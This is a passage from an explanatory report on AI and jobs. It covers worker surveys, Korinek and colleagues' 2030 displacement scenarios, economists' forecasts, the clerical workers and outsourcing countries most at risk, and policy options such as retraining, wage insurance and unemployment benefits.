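They were less enthusiastic about what the change was doing to their skills. Many could now work outside their specialty, such as database engineers building user interfaces. But some feared losing the deep knowledge that comes from solving problems by hand, which they also need to notice an agent's mistakes. The small trial in which engineers who used AI did worse on a quiz afterwards gives that fear some support.

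Some of them missed writing code, while others found they had mostly enjoyed having the finished program. They also asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. That spared them from interrupting people, but a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often. About half said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Among users of coding agents in the Stack Overflow survey, roughly 70 percent said agents saved time on particular tasks, but only 17 percent said agents had improved collaboration.

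### What people say they do and what the logs show

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. A thousand came from the general workforce, and the rest were scientists and creative professionals. In the general group, 65 percent described AI's role as mainly augmentation and 35 percent as automation, but in Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, 47 percent were augmentation and 49 percent were automation.

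The interviewees may not have been typical Claude users, and many could have used other companies' models. Some probably rewrote Claude's drafts after the conversation ended, which the logs can't show. People may also prefer to describe themselves as collaborating with AI, since 69 percent of the general group mentioned a social stigma around using it at work. Interviews can show what people do with AI's answers, though the logs are better evidence of what they ask it to do.

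AI seems to have changed people's tasks, but only to a limited extent. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos poll, 27 percent of those who used AI at work said it had replaced some of their tasks, and 21 percent said it had led them to take on new ones, according to The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change*.

### Fear of losing a job

Americans worry much more about jobs in general than about their own. The first question in the table comes from Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, the second from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), and the third from a Gallup survey reported by LatestLY.

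| Question | Who answered | Said yes | Previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years? | All adults, June 2026 | 71% | 64% (2024) |
| Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? | Workers, published September 2026 | 27% | 20% (2025) |
| Is technology likely to eliminate your job within five years? | Workers, February 2026 | 18% | 15% (2025) |

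These answers are compatible, because a person can expect AI to eliminate many jobs over 20 years but think their own is safe for the next five, and can worry about something without thinking it likely. All three measures have risen. People with less power at work are also more pessimistic. Lazer and colleagues found that 22 percent of workers with limited experience who usually follow instructions expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job within five years, compared with 9 percent of those who set their organisation's strategy.

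In June 2026, two-thirds of workers told Ipsos that they expected AI to make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). This answer combines two fears, so it doesn't show how many people expected job losses. The Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group critical of corporate power, commissioned the poll.

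### Resistance and reports of sabotage

In Gallup's February survey, many people who don't use AI at work said they prefer to work without it, while others objected on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy (Fortune, 2026). A 2025 survey for Writer found that 31 percent of employees were sabotaging their company's AI strategy, but it used the term loosely enough to include refusing to use the tools. Writer sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in blaming disappointing results on staff.

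Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, also cites a June 2026 survey of 1,005 workers by Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 percent said they were holding back because they feared becoming replaceable. Only 16 percent thought their company was adopting AI for real business value. The resisters earned about 20 percent less than people who embraced AI, probably because managers and other well-paid staff are more likely to adopt it.

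Some of this resistance is reasonable, because workers who share what they know with an AI system can lose bargaining power. These polls can't show how often workers withhold knowledge for that reason, and they are even weaker evidence of deliberate damage, such as feeding a system false data.

### People whom the surveys miss

Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI between 2023 and 2026, 6 percent had moved into a role that AI created, and 9 percent had received a promotion linked to AI. Because the poll covered only people in work, it left out those who had lost a job and not found another. If 60 out of 1,000 workers lost their jobs to AI and half of them found new ones, a survey of the 970 people in work would find 30 who had lost a job to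 AI, or 3.1 percent, instead of the true 6 percent.

In a Gallup survey of laid-off workers, only 1 percent gave AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs (Revell, 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*). Restructuring and the elimination of their role were common reasons, and either could involve AI without the worker knowing. Of the laid-off workers, 62 percent had not used AI, while around half of employed workers use it once a year at most, so the gap is fairly small. The gap was similar across ages, education levels and types of industry, HR Dive reports, and Gallup takes it as a sign that people who don't use AI are more vulnerable. But employers may also have given AI tools first to the people they most wanted to keep.

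People who were never hired are even harder to study. Payroll evidence suggests that most of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A graduate who never got a first office job has no changes at work to describe. Asking rejected applicants about AI wouldn't help much either, because employers rarely explain why they decided not to fill a job, and they may never have advertised it.

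## Whether new jobs would absorb displaced office workers

The American economy has a long record of creating new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60 percent of people employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. That is good evidence against the idea that work runs out. But the estimate covers 78 years, and it doesn't show whether the new jobs went to the people who had lost the old ones.

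### Eighty years of new job titles

The estimate comes from an index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to sort people's descriptions of their work. When people keep reporting a title that isn't in the index, officials decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "conference planner" in 1990, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. They also added "sommelier" in 2010, so some of the work counted as new is old work that became more common.

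The Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assume that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, 40 percent of its workers do new work. They checked this against the 1940 census, which kept people's full answers. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in them, though less than proportionally, so the 60 percent figure is approximate.

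If the older job titles' share of employment fell at a steady rate from 100 percent in 1940 to 40 percent in 2018, it fell by about 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, new kinds of work would absorb about 4 percent of workers in three and a half years. Someone who expects AI to take over much of office work by 2030 can therefore accept the 60 percent figure and still expect high unemployment.

The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professional jobs, with low-paid services second. Graduates have mainly gained new professional work, while people without degrees have mainly gained new work in personal and health services, so a claims clerk without a degree is more likely to find a new kind of job in care than in cybersecurity.

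Only some inventions lead to new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and of the tasks its workers do. Inventions that improved or extended an occupation's output led to new job titles and more employment, while those that automated its workers' tasks reduced employment and led to no new titles. Job losses from automation seem to have grown since 1980 without a matching increase in job gains from the other inventions, though the measures are too rough to be sure. If AI only makes claims handling cheaper, this history gives little reason to expect new kinds of work for claims clerks.

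### A model of the economy in 2030

The Anthropic Institute paper by Korinek and colleagues estimates how many displaced workers would find other jobs by 2030. Their model, like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, assigns each task to people or capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. Tasks also complement one another. For example, a new building needs both a design and wiring. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so if the price of one task rises 10 percent relative to the others, firms use only about 5 percent less of it. When AI makes some tasks cheap, a larger share of spending therefore goes to the tasks that still need people.

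The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers, and AI directly affects only these jobs in the model. Displaced workers can look for jobs in either group, but their search is much less effective outside their own. The grouping is crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, suggests that displaced workers might move into nursing, but the paper counts nurses as cognitive workers.

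Seven inputs define a scenario.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that automates the work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
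| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group (1 = same as inside) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of the shortage of workers in other occupations that employers advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 4, 12 or 30 percent as the share of the economy's work done with AI. The results for the start of 2030 are as follows.

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
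|---|---|---|---|
| GDP* | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations* | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations* | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

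*Compared with the same economy without AI.

In the substantial scenario, other occupations absorb most of the displaced workers. By 2030, about 2.5 percent of all workers have lost cognitive jobs, and 1.8 percent have moved to other occupations. In the extreme scenario, most displaced workers are still looking for work. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45 percent of the income in an economy that is a third larger, which equals about 60 percent of the income in the original economy. All of the extra income goes to owners of capital.

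### Why wages and unemployment can rise together

In the results, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third even though nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The results imply roughly the following changes for every 100 people in the labour force.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive jobs | 60 | 47 |
| Other jobs | 36 | 41 |
| Unemployed | 4 | 12 |

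Thirteen people have left cognitive jobs, but only five more people work in other occupations. With output up by a third, employers in those occupations would want about 48 workers at the old wages. They have only 41, so they raise pay to compete for workers. Employers can't easily do without these workers, just as builders can't easily do without electricians, so wages have to rise by about a third before demand falls to 41.

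The eight extra unemployed people can't fill the shortage quickly. A laid-off analyst who looks for work as an electrician searches only 4 percent as effectively as one who looks for another analyst job, and employers advertise jobs for only half of the shortage each month. Employers in cognitive occupations don't hire the analyst either, because pay in those occupations falls too slowly to make hiring worthwhile.

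### The assumptions that matter most

The number of new tasks largely determines how many people have to change occupations. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's work and automates three-quarters of that, or 9 percent. One new task for every four automated offsets 2.25 points of this, while augmentation frees another 0.7 points of labour, even after demand grows. Under the model's approximate formula, employment in other occupations therefore has to grow by 7.4 percent. Since those occupations employ about 0.6 times as many people as cognitive ones, cognitive employment falls by about 4.5 percent. The full simulation gives 3.9 percent, partly because it counts only from mid-2026. Only the number of new tasks varies in the table.

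| New tasks per 100 automated | Fall in cognitive employment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 25 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the ratio was roughly 100 between 1947 and 1987 and about 50 over the next three decades. The modest scenario therefore assumes that the recent ratio continues, while the other two assume that AI creates less new work than earlier technology did.

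The model's assumptions about new tasks are also too optimistic. In the model, all new tasks are in cognitive occupations and anyone in that group can take one on immediately, so a displaced claims clerk could start auditing a bank's AI the next day. The record since 1980 suggests that professionals would get much of that work and clerks would have to look elsewhere. But clerks move out of cognitive work more readily than professionals do. In ordinary times, 28 percent of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job find it outside cognitive work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals.

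How much of the harm appears as unemployment depends on how fast wages fall. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year, pay for cognitive work closes half of the gap to the level at which everyone would have work, and they say economists have no agreed figure for this. Changing that assumption greatly changes the results in the extreme scenario.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment |
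|---|---|---|
| All of it | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The headline unemployment figure is therefore much less certain than the broader finding that cognitive workers end up worse off. If pay is fully flexible, almost all of them keep their jobs but earn little more than half of what they would have earned without AI.

The supply of capital affects everyone's wages. If data centres and other equipment are slow to build, their owners can charge more and keep more of the gains. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7 percent higher under the baseline assumption about capital supply, but 9.2 percent lower if supply responds only a third as strongly to higher returns.

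### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so being in the middle doesn't make the substantial scenario a forecast. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce. If 12 percent of the labour force were unemployed, many households would spend less, and shops and restaurants would lay people off too. Unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore be higher than the model shows, and GDP lower.

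Workers in the model also lose nothing when they change occupation. A claims adjuster who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, but evidence shows that people who lose long-held jobs still earn much less five years later. The model doesn't follow individual workers, so it can't show how many would face such losses.

The scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which probably makes them too optimistic for people outside offices. If robots could do much of the work in warehouses and on building sites by 2030, wages there wouldn't rise as much, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Other omissions could make the scenarios too pessimistic. Anthropic says some of the economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

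### What the public and experts expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to compare the scenarios with public opinion. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

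The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of the work it could do. They expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job. Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher, cognitive employment down 4.2 percent and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Around a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

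Survey respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment, so these results depend on how the researchers converted their answers. The researchers translated six tasks out of eight into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers were asked about their own jobs, their median estimate was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours by 2030. Using that figure instead would mean AI could do about 17 percent of all tasks, below even the modest scenario's 20 percent.

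Economists expect less change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for average annual GDP growth over the five years to 2030, alongside the growth that the Anthropic Institute's scenarios imply for about the same period.

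| Forecast or scenario | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% |
| Modest scenario | 2.3% |
| Substantial scenario | 3.7% |
| Extreme scenario | 7.9% |

Even with rapid progress, the typical economist expects slightly slower growth than in the substantial scenario. Economists who expected only modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas also reject forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. According to Nolan, Moll says such growth would require five conditions, including that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology and that people keep spending on whatever it makes cheap.

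The economists in the survey expect more displaced workers to leave the labour force than to become unemployed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that they forecast 6 percent unemployment with rapid progress, half the rate in the extreme scenario. But they expect about 59 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, roughly 2 points, or about 6 million people, fewer than with slow progress. The Anthropic Institute's model holds the labour force fixed, so it would count a 60-year-old clerk who gave up looking for work as unemployed.

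Most of the economists also expected employment of general and keyboard clerks to fall by 2030, and employment in personal care and health to grow. Their survey closed in February 2026, so the 14 percent may be out of date. However, Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive, so more capable models alone won't settle the disagreement.

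### Figures that would separate the scenarios by 2028

Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, its use and the gains from it are growing. The model's equations give rough values for the years before 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
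| Work done with AI, start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026, start of 2028 | −0.2% | −0.9% | −4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026, start of 2029 | −0.3% | −2% | −11% |

At the start of 2028, employment figures would differ little between the modest and substantial scenarios, and an ordinary recession could hide the difference. A year later, the extreme scenario should be unmistakable.

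Data on AI use would show sooner which scenario is unfolding, but only if researchers track the same measure over time. In the model, 1.4 percent of work is done with AI in mid-2026, while surveys have found that Americans spend 4 to 6 percent of their working hours using it. By the surveys' measure, the country would already be above the level the substantial scenario reaches in early 2028, so growth is a safer guide than the level. Between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, work done with AI grows by about 60 percent in the modest scenario, nearly triples in the substantial one and increases more than fivefold in the extreme one. The share of firms paying for AI is a poor substitute, because it can stall while the firms that already pay use AI for far more of their work.

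The same caution applies to the labour share. Axios reports that it hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, below the substantial scenario's figure for 2030. But the model starts from a conventional 60 percent, so a further fall of about four points by 2030 would be the comparable sign. Wages may be more informative. If pay for electricians and care workers grew faster than office pay while laid-off office workers took longer to find jobs, that would fit the extreme scenario much better than the modest one.

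The number of new tasks will be hardest to observe in time, because the Census Bureau updates its index of job titles about once a decade and adds a title only after many people have begun to use it. Job adverts could give an earlier sign, particularly if they showed employers hiring former clerks to check AI's decisions or handle cases it can't.

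## Who is most at risk, and the policies proposed

Financial analysts and payroll clerks both score 50 percent on the best-known measure of exposure to AI. But an analyst who loses their job will usually have more savings and a wider choice of other work than a payroll clerk. The harm from losing a job depends largely on the worker's circumstances, which exposure scores don't measure.

### Which exposed workers could adapt

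Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well people in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They scored each occupation on four things:

- its workers' typical savings, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles
- how similar its skills are to those used in other jobs, especially large and growing occupations
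- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it.

They averaged the four scores with equal weights and ranked the results. Payroll clerks' score of 15 means that the average payroll clerk is better placed than 15 percent of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
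| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Payroll clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General secretaries | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Workers in exposed occupations are on average better able to adapt than other workers. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity, and most of them do clerical work.

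The 6.1 million figure is sensitive to small changes in the index. General office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents account for 3.8 million of these workers, and all three occupations score within three points of the cutoff. Claims clerks fall just outside it. Another version of the paper by Manning and Aguirre puts the total at 3.3 million. The finding that these workers are concentrated in clerical work is more reliable, because it holds in most of the alternative versions they tried.

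Vulnerable workers' share of employment is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But the share varies fairly little between places. It ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent across American urban areas, and is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten of them. A programme limited to a few towns would therefore miss most of the people at risk.

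The evidence behind the index comes mainly from local job losses, such as factory closures. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that the index may be less informative if AI affects many related occupations at once. A secretary's skills transfer most easily to other clerical jobs, which AI could also reduce. In that case, even clerical workers' low scores would overstate their ability to adapt.

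### Why women in clerical work stand out

About 86 percent of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers, or roughly 5.2 million, are women, according to Manning and colleagues. Women are more exposed because they hold most secretarial and clerical jobs, while men hold most jobs in construction and the manual trades, which language models can't do.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, finds that women's jobs are more at risk elsewhere too. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that in rich countries, the jobs most at risk of automation account for 9.6 percent of women's employment, nearly three times the share for men. Worldwide, the figures are 4.7 percent for women and 2.4 percent for men. The gap is smaller worldwide partly because fewer women in poorer countries have office jobs.

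In March 2026 the ILO reported that 16 percent of female-dominated occupations were in the highest exposure categories, compared with 3 percent of male-dominated ones. These figures count each occupation once, however many people work in it, so they don't show how many people are at risk.

The ILO expects AI to change the quality of jobs more than their number. A secretary might keep her job but lose the tasks that required judgment, and with them any case for a raise. If she loses the job, caring for children or parents may make it harder to move or to retrain in the evenings. Many former clerks could find work in personal and health services, but often for low pay.

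### Countries that sell office services abroad

Poorer countries have fewer office jobs for AI to affect. The ILO classes 11 percent of jobs in low-income countries as exposed to AI. For high-income countries, the figure is 34 percent in its 2025 index and 41 percent in its 2026 brief. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* predicts slower and smaller effects where electricity and internet access are unreliable. The Philippines and India are more exposed than most because workers there handle calls, claims and accounts for foreign companies.

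The Philippine outsourcing industry employed 1.8 million people in 2024, or 3.8 percent of the country's workers, and brought in revenue equal to 8.2 percent of GDP, according to AMRO, a regional economic research organisation. An International Monetary Fund working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), finds that about a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed to AI, though it seems more likely to help roughly 60 percent of them than to replace them. Outsourcing has the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement.

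So far the industry has kept growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that it had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. Revenue was up from $38 billion the year before, and employment grew at about the same rate, roughly 5 percent. By July 2026, however, job growth was slowing while revenue still rose, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). The industry association has shifted its strategy from adding workers to developing AI skills and more valuable services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

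Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, considers this growth evidence against displacement. In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes his argument that companies buy more calls when calls become cheaper. Slok also points out that Philippine unemployment fell from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026. The employment figures support him better than the unemployment rate does, because national unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points if a tenth of outsourcing workers lost their jobs and found nothing else. The recovery from the pandemic could easily have hidden a rise that small.

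Low wages probably delay automation too. According to Rogelberg, call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines and an average of $2,866 in the United States. Software that costs $1,000 a month for each worker it replaces would save money at the average US wage, but not at many Philippine employers. That protection disappears as the price falls. Paul Quintos, a professor quoted by People Matters, says foreign clients are already putting "immense pressure" on Philippine firms to adopt AI.

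Demand for some workers appears to have weakened in South Asia. Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* reports a World Bank finding that, after ChatGPT's release, job listings fell by about 20 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgment.

Countries that do outsourced office work face a further problem that exposure scores don't measure. When an American insurer automates claims work done in the United States, its customers may spend what they save at American businesses, which creates other jobs there. If it automates claims work done in Manila, the Philippines loses the wages and export income, while most of the savings stay in the United States. Taxes on the AI company's profits would probably go to the American government too.

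### Whether AI has lowered low earners' pay

Slok has also argued that AI is reducing pay rather than employment. In July 2026, he and Sania Edlich, also of Apollo, estimated that real wages in highly exposed occupations had fallen 6.7 percent behind those in other occupations since 2023. The gap was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant gap for the highest-paid quarter. Apollo may hold investments whose value depends on how AI affects companies, but the weaknesses of the estimate are a bigger concern.

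Edlich and Slok compared how pay changed between 2015–22 and 2023–25 in two groups of occupations. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to decide which occupations were highly exposed. Only 11 of the 321 occupations reached their cutoff of 0.5, and other cutoffs gave very different results.

| Cutoff for high exposure | Occupations above it | Estimated effect on real pay |
|---|---|---|
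| 0.4 | About 35 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7% (indistinguishable from zero) |

Edlich and Slok's main estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, though they describe it as lying between them. Most of the estimated effect on pay depends on including four occupations outside the seven where people use AI most: database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. If AI were holding down pay, the effect should be strongest in those seven.

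Their appendix also shows much smaller changes around ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9 percent in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4 percent in the others. It rose by 2.6 percent for customer service representatives and by 3.2 percent for data entry keyers. Much of the 6.7 percent gap must therefore come from 2025 or from changes before ChatGPT that the method counts as effects of AI. Restaurants and shops, for example, raised pay quickly in 2021 and 2022 to attract staff, so office pay could have fallen behind even if AI had no effect.

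The most dramatic figure, a 24.3 percent loss for service workers, seems to rest on a single highly exposed occupation, medical transcriptionists, whose real pay fell by only 1.5 percent between 2022 and 2024. Edlich and Slok advise caution about this result. They also suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by paying workers less. But Slok concedes that profit margins outside the largest technology companies haven't risen, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*. AI may well be slowing pay growth for some office workers, but this study is weak evidence of it.

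### Anthropic's three levels of disruption

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States that ties its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed jobs, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job, rules to slow displacement |
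| Above historical peaks | Broader and longer income support, more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching, possibly new taxes, public investment funds and a basic income |

Tying measures to a published figure would let Congress agree on the response before anyone knows which forecast is right. But unemployment is an unreliable trigger. In the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario for 2030, office and professional employment falls by nearly 4 percent while unemployment is only 4.6 percent, so none of the measures in the second row would begin. The unemployment rate would also exclude displaced workers who stopped looking for work. An ordinary recession could push unemployment to 10 percent even if AI played no part.

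Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them. It doesn't say which historical peak would mark the third level.

The framework's most definite proposals are measures that taxpayers would fund. Anthropic also lists options for taxes that would fall on AI companies and says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it isn't yet ready to recommend any. Some proposals from unions and politicians would put more of the cost on employers. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, launched a campaign in October 2025 for stronger bargaining rights over AI. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. His 2024 bill for a 32-hour week had lapsed without a vote.

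### Better data on AI and layoffs

Governments could require employers to report how they use AI and whether it has led to layoffs. Reporting costs little compared with income support, and better data would help officials choose the other policies. Anthropic also proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects in each industry.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter, and it lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. The main objection to such reporting is that employers may not know or admit why they cut a job. New York State added a question about automation to its mandatory layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered that automation was a reason.

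A layoff register would miss jobs that employers never fill. Asking employers for figures would be more useful than asking why they cut jobs. An insurer may dispute whether AI caused a job cut, but it can report how many claims it processed without a clerk, how many clerks it employed and how many it hired.

### Retraining

Two researchers at the think tank American Compass propose paying employers $10,000 a year for each trainee, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). Another proposal would create a fund for workers displaced by automation, initially with about $700 million a year. At $10,000 each, the fund would train 70,000 people, or about 1 percent of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. Training a tenth of them would cost $6.1 billion.

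Past American programmes have had mixed results. A large randomised trial of federal job training in the late 1980s found modest gains for adults and none for young people. In a later trial, career counselling and help with job searches raised earnings modestly, but adding access to funded training brought no clear extra gain within 30 months.

Short programmes linked to particular employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials in which such programmes raised participants' earnings by 12 to 34 percent. But these programmes screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, so the average gains might be smaller if they admitted everyone who loses a clerical job. Some also trained people for computer support, which AI can now partly do.

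The best evidence on exposed workers comes from Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, who in 2025 analysed more than 1.6 million spells of federally funded training and compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Workers from highly exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25 percent less than other trainees. Those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than exposed workers who chose more general training. This is a reason to doubt that courses in "AI skills" are the best choice for former clerks.

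Employers could also retrain their own staff, but accounting and tax rules discourage it. The Next Web reports that a firm can present severance pay as a one-off charge, which investors tend to ignore, whereas retraining appears in its running costs every quarter. One encouraging exception is Ikea, which automated much of its call-centre work and retrained staff as interior design advisers. That service is now reportedly worth about €1.3 billion, but most insurers don't have such an obvious new service to sell.

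### Wage insurance

For nearly two decades, the US programme for workers displaced by trade offered wage insurance to people aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid less than about $50,000. The insurance covered half of the drop in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let its authority to do so lapse.

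Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who were just old enough for the wage insurance when they lost their jobs with others who were slightly too young. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more over the following years. The government saved enough in unemployment benefits and gained enough in income tax to cover the cost. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results.

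The wage insurance payments end after two years, while displaced workers' earnings can stay lower for much longer. The insurance may also encourage people to take the first job they find instead of searching for one that uses their skills. It pays nothing to people who can't find work, so it suits a labour market in which displaced clerks can find other jobs, but only at lower pay.

### Unemployment insurance

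Unemployment insurance gives people time to search for suitable work and keeps them spending at local businesses. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. A federal programme created in 1970 extends them when unemployment is high, but the extensions can start late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic proposes making extensions automatic and the same in every state.

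Research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic, which Anthropic cites, found that longer unemployment benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work, the usual objection to them. They might discourage people more when jobs are plentiful, which is a good reason to link extensions to economic conditions. At an illustrative $400 a week, an extra 13 weeks of benefits for a million people would cost $5.2 billion.

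Many states still run benefits on old computer systems that took months to handle emergency changes during the pandemic and paid billions of dollars in error. Replacing those systems would help in any recession. Many poorer countries have much less of a benefits system to repair. Only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection, such as a pension or unemployment benefit.

In the United States, unemployment benefits depend on past earnings, so graduates who never get a first job don't qualify. Anthropic's proposed payments to new job seekers would cover them, though officials would have to check that applicants had looked for work.

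### Taxes on labour, capital and AI

In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 percent, while the rate on software and equipment had fallen to about 5 percent.

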